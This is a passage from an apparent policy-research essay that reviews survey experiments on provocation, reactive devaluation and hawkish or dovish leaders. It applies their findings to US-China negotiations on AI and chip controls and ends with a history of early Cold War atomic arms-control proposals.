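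The loss of one plane raised support for force from a minority of respondents to a clear majority. It also raised the share willing to run at least a low risk of war from 42 to 58 per cent. Telling respondents that the United States had a military advantage in the area, instead of a disadvantage, made little difference; the estimated effects of the attack were about six to ten times as large.

An attack also gives people information about the attacker. Someone who reads that China shot down a plane may reasonably conclude that China is more aggressive than they had thought, and want to resist for that reason. To separate the effect of the harm from the effect of this information, the researchers used what they call a hypothetical natural experiment. In a natural experiment, chance sorts people into groups much as a researcher would. Here, chance determines what happens within the story. In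 both versions, a Chinese plane makes several dangerously close passes at an American one. The planes narrowly miss each other in one version and collide on the third pass in the other. Because the Chinese pilot is equally reckless in both, readers should learn the same things about China.

The design appears to have worked, because readers of the collision and the near miss gave similar ratings of China's military strength and intentions, while readers of the deliberate attack rated its intentions as more aggressive. Support for force was still 12 points higher after the collision than after the near miss. Tolerance of military deaths and of war were also higher, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang concede that a few readers might have inferred from the collision that the Chinese pilot took bigger risks.

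The storm served as a placebo because it killed the pilot without provocation. People sometimes persist with a failing project to justify what they have already lost. If that were the cause here, the storm death should have hardened respondents too, since the pilot was serving the same policy. It had no detectable effect on any of the four measures of resolve. The researchers therefore think provocation comes from concern for reputation and honour. After the attack or the collision, respondents attached more importance to punishing China and honouring the dead pilot, and less to avoiding a costly conflict.

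The experiment is strong evidence that harm from a rival can make citizens more willing to fight. It is weaker evidence about threats, since China's wish to keep American forces out was the same in every version and only the incident changed. A fatal collision is also a far greater provocation than a speech or a licensing rule. The researchers do not claim that pressure always backfires, and they leave open when it does and when it works.

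Their review of historical cases gives some guidance, although they chose cases where provocation seemed to have occurred. Incidents appeared to provoke more when they were public, explicit, disrespectful and deliberate, and when nobody apologised. A demand could provoke people without any violence. In the XYZ Affair of the 1790s, French officials demanded bribes from American diplomats, and the American public responded with anger and support for a stronger military. Apologies seem to have calmed several later disputes, including the one after an American and a Chinese plane collided near Hainan in 2001. On this evidence, how Washington announces a chip restriction could affect China's reaction separately from what the restriction does.

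### Demands and hostile words

A demand might also fail because of what psychologists call reactance, the urge to resist a demand that feels like a threat to one's freedom to choose. If a salesman presses a shopper to buy a coat, she may leave without it, even if she would have picked it herself. Unlike concern for honour or reputation, which depends on what others will think of someone who gives way, reactance could occur when nobody else is watching. So although Kurizaki's private threats protect a leader from his public, he could still resist out of irritation at receiving an order.

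Much of the research on reactance deals with health advice. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 studies with 10,658 participants to examine the effects of freedom-threatening language in such messages, partly because earlier research had given inconsistent answers about how reactance affects persuasion. A smoker's resentment of a leaflet is weak evidence of how a government would respond to a proposed treaty, because a government has ministries to weigh the consequences and weeks to calm down. A direct test for diplomacy would keep the consequences of refusing the same and vary only the source of the pressure, telling some respondents that a foreign government demanded a change and others that circumstances required it. The scenario in which the pilot dies in a storm allows a similar comparison for losses, but not for demands.

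An experiment on an Arctic dispute comes closer to the decision a target faces, because it tested how an adversary's words affect approval of a compromise. In *A Preference for War*, Gottfried and Trager (2016) told a large national sample of American adults about competing American and Russian claims to resource-rich territory. They randomly varied how aggressively the Russian leader spoke, whether the dispute ended in a settlement or a war, and how much of the territory each country got. Respondents then said whether they approved of how the president had handled the dispute.

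Approval of a president who fought and won was 18 points higher if the Russian leader had spoken aggressively. The same rhetoric lowered approval of settlements that gave the United States less than half. To explain this, Gottfried and Trager argue that people accept an outcome more readily when they feel they had a say in it, and that a belligerent opponent makes a compromise look imposed.

Respondents also cared a great deal about an even split. Raising the American share from 30 to 50 per cent pleased them much more than raising it from nothing to 30, and settlements that gave the United States more than half reduced approval. Arena disputed this part of the argument in a symposium on the article, *War Public References and Survey Experiments*, noting that some key results also fit models in which people simply want more. His objection concerns fairness, and the effect of hostile words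 on approval for war doesn't depend on it.

The 18 points measure enthusiasm for a victorious war, which is not the alternative to AI talks, so the finding about compromise is more useful here. If hostile words reduce support most for unequal settlements, they would matter most when a government asks for more than it offers, for example by demanding inspections of Chinese laboratories while keeping its own closed. Requiring both sides to report accidents is closer to an equal settlement, and a leader could probably defend it at home even after a hostile speech from abroad.

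Publicity may provoke people even when they already know about the threat. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* describes an online experiment conducted in the summer of 2022 in 11 countries and territories, including Australia, India, Japan, Taiwan and Vietnam. Respondents first read about an accidental clash with Chinese forces. Both governments were keeping it secret, and China had privately threatened military force and economic punishment. Respondents then learned that Beijing had told its own citizens about the standoff. Depending on the version, this news came with a threatening official statement, calls for war on the Chinese internet, or street protests in China.

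More than 35 per cent of respondents changed their view of how their own government should respond, and more of them moved towards confrontation than towards avoiding it. Australians tended to doubt that Chinese popular anger meant much, and their support for a military response rose. In Vietnam, support for military confrontation fell, and respondents took street protests more seriously than online anger. There was limited evidence of deterrence in the Philippines, Japan, India and New Zealand. The study compared each person's answers before and after receiving the news, but it had no control group that answered twice without the news, so some of the change may have come from asking the questions again. Still, the overall shift towards confrontation fits the theoretical argument that yielding to a public threat is harder than yielding to a private one.

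### What Chinese citizens accept from their own government

In most AI diplomacy, the United States makes the demands and China decides how to respond, so experiments on Chinese respondents are more relevant than those on Americans. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang ran one of their pilot studies in China and got results similar to those from the United States. Other researchers have asked what Chinese citizens think when their government talks tough, holds back or makes a concession.

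Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two experiments in China on territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded some respondents of selected recent events. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when the government had first made an explicit threat to use force. This resembles what Tomz found in the United States and suggests that a one-party state can also make it harder for itself to back down. But respondents approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government did not carry out. A Chinese ministry that promises unspecified "countermeasures" against a chip rule may therefore gain some approval at home and still leave its leaders free to attend talks. American officials could be wrong to read such a statement as a refusal.

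Weiss and Dafoe also found that approval rose when messages justified restraint now by pointing to success later, or recalled a shared history of injustice at the hands of foreign powers. Appeals to grievance carry a risk, however. In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) found that the public disapproved more when leaders invoked a foreign provocation and then failed to act toughly. Their evidence came from two further survey experiments and a quasi-experiment built around real American naval patrols in the South China Sea. Their argument applies whether the provocation is real, remembered or exaggerated.

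The two sets of results are compatible if citizens see an old injustice as a reason for patience and a new one as a reason to act. They also imply that the two governments share responsibility for public pressure. Washington decides whether to issue a chip rule just before a meeting, but Beijing decides whether to describe the rule to its citizens as a technical nuisance or a national insult. Calling it an insult makes it harder for Beijing to explain why it is attending.

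How a Chinese leader explains a concession can change its reception. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, presented Chinese respondents in 2015 with a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan in which China's leader makes concessions. They measured a baseline level of approval for conceding and then tried five different accounts of it. Quek and Johnston found that approval rose above the baseline when the leader

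- pledged to use economic sanctions instead of force,
- appealed to China's identity as a peaceful country,
- cited the cost of conflict to China's development, or
- accepted mediation by the United Nations.

It fell below the baseline when the leader backed down in the face of American military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks.

This is the most direct evidence that a threat can make a deal harder to accept domestically. The threat could do this without worsening China's position, because it changed the reason for the concession to one that respondents disliked. Quek and Johnston conclude that an American strategy of imposing costs may leave Chinese leaders less room to compromise, but only if public opinion constrains them. For AI, the successful justifications suggest that a Chinese leader would find it easier to accept limits in the name of China's own development, or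 through the United Nations, than as a response to American pressure.

Economic pressure could work differently from military threats. In *Harnessing the Masses*, Jiahua Yue (2021) studied its effects during the trade war that began in 2018, surveying more than 3,000 Chinese citizens in August 2018 and January 2019. He randomly assigned respondents to different outcomes of the dispute over American tariffs, based on the real negotiations, and measured their approval of the government. He then estimated how much of the difference in approval between standing firm and backing down was explained by each of two beliefs. Respondents approved of standing firm more if they thought it improved China's reputation for resolve, and less if they thought it caused economic losses.

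In August, concern about economic losses lowered approval for standing firm by less than a fifth as much as concern for reputation raised it. By January, when the trade war had escalated, it lowered approval by about half as much. Among respondents with a more favourable view of the United States, the two effects were almost equal in size. Yue found a similar change in more than 500,000 posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. As the conflict went on, users wrote less about China's resolute stance and more about the economy and the chances of a settlement.

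These results support part of the case for pressure. Sustained economic harm made defiance less popular, which a simple account of Chinese nationalism would not predict. But reputation remained the stronger concern for most respondents after months of tariffs. Estimates of how these concerns affected approval are less secure than the comparison between randomly assigned groups, because Yue could not randomly assign people's beliefs about reputation or the economy, and something else may have affected both those beliefs and their approval.

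Chip controls probably fall between tariffs and military threats. Like tariffs, they do economic damage, but most of it reaches ordinary people indirectly, through companies that cannot buy the hardware. Citizens who don't feel the loss themselves may give more weight to the insult. If so, public support for defying chip controls would weaken more slowly than support for defying tariffs did. None of the Chinese experiments described here covered semiconductors, so this is only an inference from Yue's two mechanisms.

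Chinese respondents sometimes became less hawkish after reading about Western firmness. Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang (2024), in *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War*, surveyed 4,008 people in China in June 2022 and another 3,193 a year later. The comparison group read a news item about a Chinese festival. The others read about the Russian invasion, and some of them also read about Western sanctions on Russia or Western military aid to Ukraine. News of the invasion alone raised support for using force against Taiwan by 0.21 points in the first survey and 0.18 in the second, on a five-point scale. Reading about the military aid weakened this effect and especially reduced support for an outright invasion of Taiwan. Reading about the sanctions weakened it only slightly.

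This result may differ from Quek and Johnston's because Western governments were resisting Russia and the news items demanded nothing of China, so respondents could revise their estimates of what a war would cost without feeling that their country had submitted to anyone. If so, visible strength can discourage an adversary's public as long as it doesn't come with a demand. But the two experiments differ in several other ways, including the year, the dispute and the question, so the comparison can only suggest this explanation.

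### From public opinion to a leader's decision

The experiments help to predict whether leaders will negotiate only if those leaders share the public's reactions or worry about them.

Tomz found that politicians expect audience costs. In 2006 he and three students interviewed 75 of the 646 members of the British House of Commons, and 47 of them took part in an experiment that used nearly the same story American respondents had read. Among those who read that a prime minister had made an empty threat, 59 per cent expected most voters to disapprove, compared with 15 per cent of those who read that the prime minister had stayed out. The 44-point difference is uncertain, with a plausible range of 19 to 66, because so few members took part. It is also larger than the effect Tomz measured among American citizens, which may mean that politicians overestimate the danger, though the samples came from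 different countries and the questions were not identical. The experiment measured how politicians thought voters would react, and politicians may still act in ways they expect voters to disapprove of.

Tomz also asked the members whether a democratic leader or a dictator would be more likely to lose power after backing down in a military confrontation. Forty-six per cent chose the democratic leader, 32 per cent chose the dictator, and the rest saw no difference. The sample was too small to establish that the first view was more common among members as a whole. Members who chose the dictator said that he cannot share the blame, that he depends on looking strong, and that he may be killed if he loses office. These are British members' guesses about politics in other countries, but they are a reason not to assume that Xi could accept a humiliating agreement more easily than an American president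 could.

Chinese officials may be no calmer than the public. Jessica Chen Weiss examined five surveys of Chinese citizens, internet users and elites, and found that their attitudes were more hawkish than dovish overall. Internet users and elites favored investing in military strength and relying on it even more than ordinary citizens did. The surveys measured general attitudes, which may not predict how someone reacts to a particular threat, but they count against the idea that provocation only inflames public opinion, which calmer officials can ignore.

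Leaders can also resist public anger when they have a reason to. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet Union shot down an American plane and killed its pilot, nearly the same incident that strongly moved respondents in the East China Sea experiment. President John F. Kennedy's military commanders pressed him to strike back. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang recount that Kennedy instead offered the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a deal, and Khrushchev accepted it.

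These scenarios differ considerably from AI talks. Most concern territory or the use of force, and no respondents were asked whether their government should attend a negotiation on AI. A government that stands firm over an island risks war to keep something its citizens value, but refusing a meeting about AI accidents wouldn't protect anything most of them would notice. Attending is also easier to defend at home than conceding. Provocation is therefore more likely to affect which terms a government accepts than whether it sends a delegation, and it should matter most when the terms are public and favour the other side.

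The Chinese state also has considerable influence over how angry the public becomes. The Communist Party practises what it calls "public opinion channeling", which the Asia Society report compares to opening and closing the sluice gates of a dam. Officials can direct anger towards an issue through official statements, nationalist commentators and looser censorship. During a standoff with the Philippines at Scarborough Shoal in 2012, threatening editorials in state media set off many online calls for war. The Philippines soon returned to negotiations, and China gained control of the shoal. But a 2016 campaign against South Korea over an American missile defence system probably hardened Seoul's commitment to the deployment at first.

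This control is incomplete. Aksoy and colleagues report that many Chinese citizens were angry that their military had not done more when US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022 despite Chinese warnings. Yue found that social media posts about the trade war differed considerably from official messages. He also notes that American politicians took the gloomy public mood in China as a sign that the regime was fragile, which could have encouraged them to keep up the pressure.

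A Chinese negotiator who says that the public would never accept a certain clause may thus be describing a real constraint, one that his government has created, or a bargaining position. Outsiders can look for clues in how state media cover a dispute. In 2017, during a 72-day standoff with India near the border with Bhutan, Beijing issued more than 20 official statements and warned that the public was losing patience. In a much graver incident in 2020, dozens of soldiers died in clashes on the disputed border with India, but Beijing tried to keep its own citizens from learning much about it. Similarly limited coverage of a new American chip rule in Chinese state media in the weeks before a meeting would suggest that Beijing wanted to keep its freedom to negotiate.

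## Experiments on offers: who proposes, and how it is framed

People sometimes rate a proposal lower, or even turn it down, because an adversary made it. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation. Provocation and reactance start with a threat or a demand, but reactive devaluation can occur even when an offer is polite and its terms are fair. Beijing or Washington will see who proposed any limits on AI, so a government that wants its rival to negotiate has to consider who makes the proposal as well as what it contains.

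### One plan, three authors

In 1986 Lee Ross, Constance Stillinger and colleagues asked pedestrians in the United States about a plan for both superpowers to make drastic cuts in their nuclear weapons. The plan was always the same, but the researchers varied whom they named as its author. When they named President Ronald Reagan, 90 per cent of respondents thought the plan would favour the United States or treat both sides evenly. The figure was 80 per cent when they named a group of policy analysts and 44 per cent when they named the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

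Most of the difference came from the adversary's name. The plan did 36 points worse under Gorbachev's name than under the analysts', but only 10 points better under Reagan's. People stopped on a street cannot work out what a nuclear cut would do to the military balance, though, so they probably relied on the author's name more than a government official would. They were also judging who would gain from the plan, and someone can think a deal slightly favours the other side and still want to sign it.

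The effect also appeared among people with direct experience of the conflict in question. Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, found that Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both devalued a Palestinian plan when the researchers ascribed it to the "other side". They also found that Arabs and hawkish Jews, but not dovish Jews, saw a proposal from the then-dovish Israeli government as relatively bad for their own people and relatively good for their adversaries.

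The hawkish Jews devalued an offer from their own government, so the adversary in this effect can be a domestic opponent. Members of Congress who think a president is soft on China might view his AI agreement with much the same suspicion as a Chinese draft, and hardliners in Beijing could react the same way to a compromise drafted by their own diplomats.

### Why people mark down an adversary's offer

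*Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) discusses the effect, and psychologists have suggested several causes. One is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. This may explain why people dislike making concessions in general, but it can't explain the gap by itself, because the concessions in the Reagan-Gorbachev plan were identical whoever proposed it. Another is naive realism, the belief that one sees the world as it is and that people who disagree must be biased. Someone who believes this would expect a rival's idea of a fair deal to be slanted.

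People may also read the same words differently depending on who wrote them. In their third study, Maoz and colleagues examined how far such differences in interpretation account for the devaluation. In an AI agreement, a clause requiring "access to computing facilities for verification" might look to an American reader like a safeguard if Washington had drafted it, but like cover for industrial espionage if Beijing had. The effect would be strongest for vague clauses, which is a problem for diplomats because they often rely on vague wording to reach a first agreement.

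Another explanation is that people assume a fixed pie, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a study of Israeli attitudes to a two-state solution, warns that this assumption can lead people to reject good proposals. But it also argues that the belief "what is good for them is bad for us" is not necessarily irrational. When someone is unsure what a proposal is worth, an opponent's support for it is evidence about its value.

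Suppose an official can't tell whether a plan is balanced, which would be worth 4 to her country, or tilted against it, which would be worth −2. If a neutral expert wrote the plan and both possibilities are equally likely, its expected value is 2 − 1, or 1, so she should accept it. If a rival proposed it, and she thinks the rival would be three times as likely to propose a tilted plan as a balanced one, the chance that it is balanced falls to one in four. Its expected value is then 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, so it is rational for her to refuse the same text she should accept from the expert.

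Ross and Stillinger's percentages are compatible with this kind of reasoning, so they don't prove the pedestrians were biased. But the two explanations lead to different predictions. If the official is drawing a sensible inference, she should care less about who wrote the terms once her own specialists have checked them, whereas their report will make little difference if she simply dislikes anything the rival wants. A sensible inference should also depend on the subject. A rival's enthusiasm for a limit on how many chips the other side may own is a reason to worry, but its enthusiasm for sharing reports of dangerous accidents is at least partly good news, because that arrangement is worthless unless both sides carry it out.

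On either explanation, a sender can improve an offer's chances by drawing less attention to its own authorship. The analysts' plan did nearly as well as Reagan's, which suggests that a proposal from scientists or a third country could avoid much of the discount. This fits Quek and Johnston's finding that Chinese respondents approved of a concession more when their leader had accepted United Nations mediation. A government could also work out a draft in private and let the rival announce it. A president who wants credit at home will be tempted to do the opposite and say that the agreement was his idea and that he made the other side accept it.

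### Why a hawk can sell an agreement at home

The reputation of the person making the offer also matters. International relations scholars call a leader who favours coercion and confrontation a "hawk" and one who favours compromise a "dove". They have long argued that hawks find it easier to make peace with a rival, and the usual example is President Richard Nixon, an anti-communist who visited China in 1972. Voters know less about foreign affairs than their leaders do, so when a dove proposes a deal, they can't tell whether conditions justify it or whether he would have proposed one anyway. A hawk's support is better evidence that the deal is sound, because hawks dislike such deals.

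Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, built this argument into a formal model of arms control. A country devotes a share m of its resources to its military, and its rival devotes a share M. A politician in the first country values the outcome at

(1 − m) + g × m / (m + M).

The first term is what the country has left to consume. The second is its share of a contested international good, such as influence over a region, which depends on how the two military efforts compare. The weight g is higher for hawks, who care more about the contest.

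A hypothetical example shows why a hawk's signature is informative. Suppose the United States spends 30 per cent of its resources on its military and its rival spends 20. A proposed treaty would cut the American share to 25 per cent and the rival's to 5, but the rival might cheat and stay at 20. If g is 0.8 for a dovish president and 1.8 for a hawkish one, the formula gives each president's preferred level of American effort.

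| President | If the rival stays at 20% | If the rival cuts to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Dove (g = 0.8) | 20% | 15% |
| Hawk (g = 1.8) | 40% | 25% |

The dove wants to cut American spending whatever the rival does, so he would sign even if he expected it to cheat. The hawk wants to raise spending to 40 per cent unless the rival cuts its own. Senators who haven't seen the president's intelligence can therefore treat a hawk's signature, but not a dove's, as evidence that he expects the rival to comply.

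In Kreps, Saunders and Schultz's account, doves can still get treaties ratified, but they have to concede more than hawks do. Some senators are defence specialists who know as much as the president does about whether the rival will comply. If one of them endorses the treaty, other senators can be more confident that the rival will comply. These specialists tend to be more hawkish than their colleagues and can demand concessions in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call these concessions the ratification premium. The endorsement is informative even though everyone knows what the president conceded to get it, because a specialist would demand much more to endorse a treaty that he expected the rival to break.

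Their historical examples compare Republican and Democratic presidents. The Senate approved Nixon's first agreement limiting strategic arms by 88 votes to 2, and George W. Bush's Moscow Treaty by 94 to 0. Barack Obama's New START treaty passed by 71 to 26 after he agreed to a major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal, and only 32 per cent of voting Republicans supported it. Jimmy Carter nearly won enough support for his own strategic arms treaty by offering higher defence spending, but a series of crises made the Soviet Union look less trustworthy and the concessions he needed to make became too large. Still, the overall rate of ratification does not differ significantly between the parties, so these concessions seem to have won Democrats roughly the support that Republicans gained from their reputation.

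Under this model, some hostile measures may be needed to win domestic support for an AI agreement. An American president whom Congress distrusted on China might offer tighter chip controls or more money for military AI in return for its support. Officials in Beijing could easily conclude from the controls that the offer to negotiate was insincere. The model leaves out this reaction because it treats the foreign state's position as fixed. Kreps and colleagues note that Moscow does not seem to have objected to the spending increases that Carter and Obama promised, but those increases didn't take anything away from the Soviet Union or Russia, whereas chip controls deprive China of hardware.

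The hawk's advantage should also be smaller when no legislature has to approve the agreement. Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons needed no vote. Kreps and colleagues expect presidents who face a high premium to avoid ratification where they can, but note that even an informal agreement may need legislation to carry it out.

Ordinary voters may matter less here than the Senate. In a Pew survey shortly before the vote on New START, 83 per cent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the treaty. When voters do pay attention, hawks appear to have an advantage. In survey experiments published in 2019, respondents had more confidence in a policy of improving relations with a rival when a hawk pursued it, and they came to see the hawk as a moderate. Hawks kept this advantage whether the policy succeeded or failed.

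A leader gets this advantage by doing something his reputation suggests he would avoid. Talking tough before a negotiation is not enough. Harsh speeches may help build the reputation, but they benefit him at home only when he compromises, and by then they may have made the rival less willing to compromise with him.

### How the other side receives a hawk's offer

A hawkish reputation that helps a leader at home can work against him abroad, because a friendly gesture from him looks out of character and the country receiving it may suspect a trick. Political scientists tested this in spring 2021 with two experiments on American adults, with 2,186 and 2,389 respondents. Respondents read about a tense rivalry with Russia in the Arctic in 2027, in which a fictional Russian leader announced that he hoped to find common ground and was closing military bases in the region. The researchers randomly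 described him as favouring either military or diplomatic solutions, and varied how many bases he closed. They then asked whether the United States should close some of its own.

In one experiment the United States was the stronger power in the Arctic. In the other, Russia was.

| Stronger side before the gesture | Russian gesture | Support for closing American bases | Extra support if the Russian leader was a dove |
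|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Closes 1 of 7 bases | 37% | 16 points |
| United States | Closes 5 of 7 bases | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia | Closes 1 of 9 bases | 18% | About 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance |
| Russia | Closes 7 of 9 bases | 44% | 6 points |

When the United States was stronger and the gesture was small, only about 30 per cent of respondents wanted to reciprocate a hawk's offer. Respondents were also 31 percentage points more likely to believe that a dove wanted peace than that a hawk did. A large sacrifice raised support for hawks and doves alike, but did not detectably narrow the gap between them. The researchers had expected it to make up for a hawkish reputation, as the theory of costly reassurance would suggest.

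A leader seen as sincere still got little support if his gesture left the United States weaker than Russia. Respondents again thought the dove more sincere, by 31 points, but most didn't want to close bases while Russia had more. A gesture large enough to reverse the balance raised support from 18 to 44 per cent, a far larger effect than reputation had.

This bears on American offers to China, because the United States has the advantage in advanced chips. If Chinese respondents reasoned as Americans did in the weaker position, a warmer tone or a more trusted president would do little to win support for limits that froze the American lead. A substantial concession on the lead itself might do much more, but American officials have ruled that out. The comparison is loose, because Chinese respondents may react differently, and closing a base is a military act that is easier to picture than a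 change in a licensing rule.

The researchers also found the same pattern among respondents who most resembled political elites in traits such as education, income and interest in politics. Real officials, however, have intelligence reports as well as reputations to judge by. They may also value a hawk as a partner because they know he is better placed to get an agreement approved.

### Whether a hard reputation helps overall

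A leader with a hawkish reputation can therefore win support for an agreement at home more easily, but foreign governments are less likely to believe his offers. In *To Agree or Not to Agree*, Goldfien (2025) argues that the stronger effect depends on whether voters can remove the leader. An elected leader needs public support for a deal, so a hawk's credibility at home helps both him and the foreign government, which wants a partner who can deliver. A leader who doesn't face voters needs their support less, so the foreign government would rather deal with a dove, who is keener to reach agreement.

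Goldfien thinks this holds even for autocrats who answer to a small elite. The hawk's advantage depends on the leader knowing more than the people who judge him, and senior members of a regime usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge whether an agreement is safe without relying on the leader's reputation. But they might understand an agreement and still oppose it. Weiss found hawkish views among Chinese elites, which suggests that a dovish leader in Beijing could face this kind of resistance.

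Goldfien's evidence comes from two cases, the end of the Cold War and the peace between Egypt and Israel in the late 1970s. In each, a hawk led the democracy (Reagan and Menachem Begin) and a dove led the autocracy (Gorbachev and Anwar Sadat). Goldfien finds that Reagan and Begin needed their reputations to win support at home, while Gorbachev and Sadat had room to take bold steps and saw the value of a partner who could bring his own country along. Because both cases had the same pairing of leaders and ended in success, they show how such a pairing can work, but not how often it fails or how two hawks would have done.

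*Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation* argues that an adversary has reason to concede more to a dove who faces hawkish opposition at home, because refusing may bring a less conciliatory leader to power. By this logic, a Chinese negotiator might prefer to settle with a president who wants an agreement rather than wait for a critic to replace him. The negotiator would need to believe that the critics could win and that the agreement would survive if they did.

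A hard reputation on China probably helps an American president most after the two sides have agreed on terms and he needs support from Congress, and probably hurts him most at the start, when Beijing is deciding whether his invitation is genuine. Neither effect depends much on how insulting he is. A president with a long record of firmness on China could still issue a courteous invitation, and on this evidence he would keep most of the benefit at home while giving Beijing one less reason to doubt him. The case for a hard reputation is weaker for a Chinese leader, because he has no Senate to persuade and American audiences would trust him less.

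### How the offer and the race are described

Governments can also choose which reasons to give for cooperating. American officials often appeal to moral duty, which may work with Americans but appears to do little in China. Gueorguiev found in *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* that Chinese internet users were not sensitive to moralistic rhetoric. He infers that American officials might have more success getting Chinese leaders to condemn the invasion of Ukraine if they stressed the risks to China's economy and reputation. He also thinks that Washington can push back against Chinese economic conduct now while offering the prospect of mutually beneficial relations later. By the same reasoning, an American invitation to AI talks would be more effective if it described how an accident could harm China than if it appealed to a shared responsibility to humanity.

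The sender's own public has to accept talks as well, and may hear about AI mainly as a race with a rival. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested several ways of describing this race in a 2018 survey of Americans, which they reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles:

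- a National Security Council official said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China,
- Elon Musk was quoted in an article warning that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, or
- Stephen Hawking was quoted in an article with the same warning, saying that AI should serve all people and not destroy civilisation.

Respondents then rated two policies. The first was to invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the race worse. The second was to work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if the United States had to give up some advantages.

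The articles did little to change people's views, except that the one quoting Musk reduced agreement with investing in military AI by 27 per cent. It did not clearly raise support for cooperation. The article quoting Hawking carried the same warning about war but had no such effect, so the warning alone can't explain the result. Respondents may have trusted Musk more on technology, or the appeal to humanity may have distracted from Hawking's warning. The result may also be due to chance. Three articles and two policies required six tests, and if these were independent and each had a one-in-twenty chance of a false positive, at least one false positive would occur about a quarter of the time.

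Zhang and Dafoe's design also can't measure the effect of race talk, because even the respondents who saw no article had read that a race was beginning. The nationalist message may have had no detectable effect because the introduction had already influenced all the respondents. The survey also predates the American chip controls of 2022 and the release of ChatGPT, and Americans who had barely thought about AI in 2018 may now hold views that are harder to change.

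The pattern of answers may be more durable than the effects of the articles. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both policies, and support for one was almost uncorrelated with support for the other (−0.05). Of those who wanted cooperation, 29 per cent also wanted more investment in military AI. Only those who had read the Musk article tended to see the two as alternatives. This gives an American president some freedom, since many voters wouldn't regard talks with China as a retreat from competition. He could also keep domestic support for arming while negotiating, a combination that Beijing finds hard to take seriously.

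Americans in the survey also didn't think their country was clearly ahead. Forty-six per cent rated American AI research above average or best in the world, and 52 per cent said the same of China's. Zhang and Dafoe warned that exaggerating China's abilities could worsen tensions. The Arctic experiments suggest this warning deserves attention, because people who believed their side was weaker were much less willing to return a small concession.

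Warnings about AI itself may work differently from warnings about a race. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, in January 2026. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of its military uses, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that some respondents may see a dangerous technology as one their own country needs. If so, a speech about AI's power and danger could increase support for building weapons with it, unless the speaker also explains why an agreement would make the country safer. The survey can't establish that such a speech would have this effect, because it compared people who already held different views and didn't test what happens when those views change.

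People who favoured a hard line in foreign policy also tended to support military AI more. But in every country surveyed, fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of the six uses that Jungherr and colleagues described. An offer to keep humans in charge of decisions to kill would therefore start with more public sympathy on both sides than an offer to restrict military AI in general, and either government could present it as something its citizens already wanted.

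## Cold War arms control: what followed hostile and conciliatory postures

American and Soviet leaders responded to real threats, insults and offers, and some of them recorded their reasons. The order of events can rule out some explanations, because a speech cannot cause an earlier decision, but it can't prove that a speech caused what followed. The records are also lopsided. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) had to concentrate on American decisions because historians have written much less about the Soviet side of the first atomic negotiations.

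### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In late December 1945, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on controlling atomic energy. The following March, a committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority finished an American plan under which countries would hand over all dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation, which would also control the raw materials. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment for cheating.

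Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal, made it tougher. He opened his speech to the commission on 14 June 1946 with "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He wanted the new authority to be able to impose sanctions that no country could veto in the Security Council. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were in place.

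Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied a few days later without directly criticising Baruch. He proposed a convention to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, possibly followed by a system of enforcement. Each plan required the other side to give up its main advantage first. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while only the Americans had the bomb, and the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building their own.

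*Arms Control and Soviet Grand Strategy* (Pilat, 1988) attributes the Soviet refusal mainly to Moscow's unwillingness to let an agreement make its nuclear inferiority permanent. Pilat's agreement with the plan's critics on this point is notable because he worked at Los Alamos, where the United States designs nuclear weapons, and thought the Soviet counter-proposals were deliberately unverifiable. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports that Boudreaux and colleagues similarly infer that a rival is unlikely to consider an AI proposal fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

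Better wording would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe consider its failure to have had more than enough causes. Mistrust had been growing since early 1945, the two countries had conflicting interests around the world, and by the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost hope in international control. That July, while the commission was still at work, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. Baruch's public stand on the veto may still have done some harm, because it made any weaker agreement look like a retreat.

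President Dwight Eisenhower later made two public offers in much warmer language. In December 1953 he proposed Atoms for Peace, under which countries would contribute some of their atomic material to an international agency for civilian use. The Soviet government objected that most of the material would still go into bombs, but it agreed in principle to discuss the idea, and exchanges began the next month. In July 1955 he proposed Open Skies, which would have let the two countries fly over each other's territory to check for war preparations. Moscow rejected this within two weeks.

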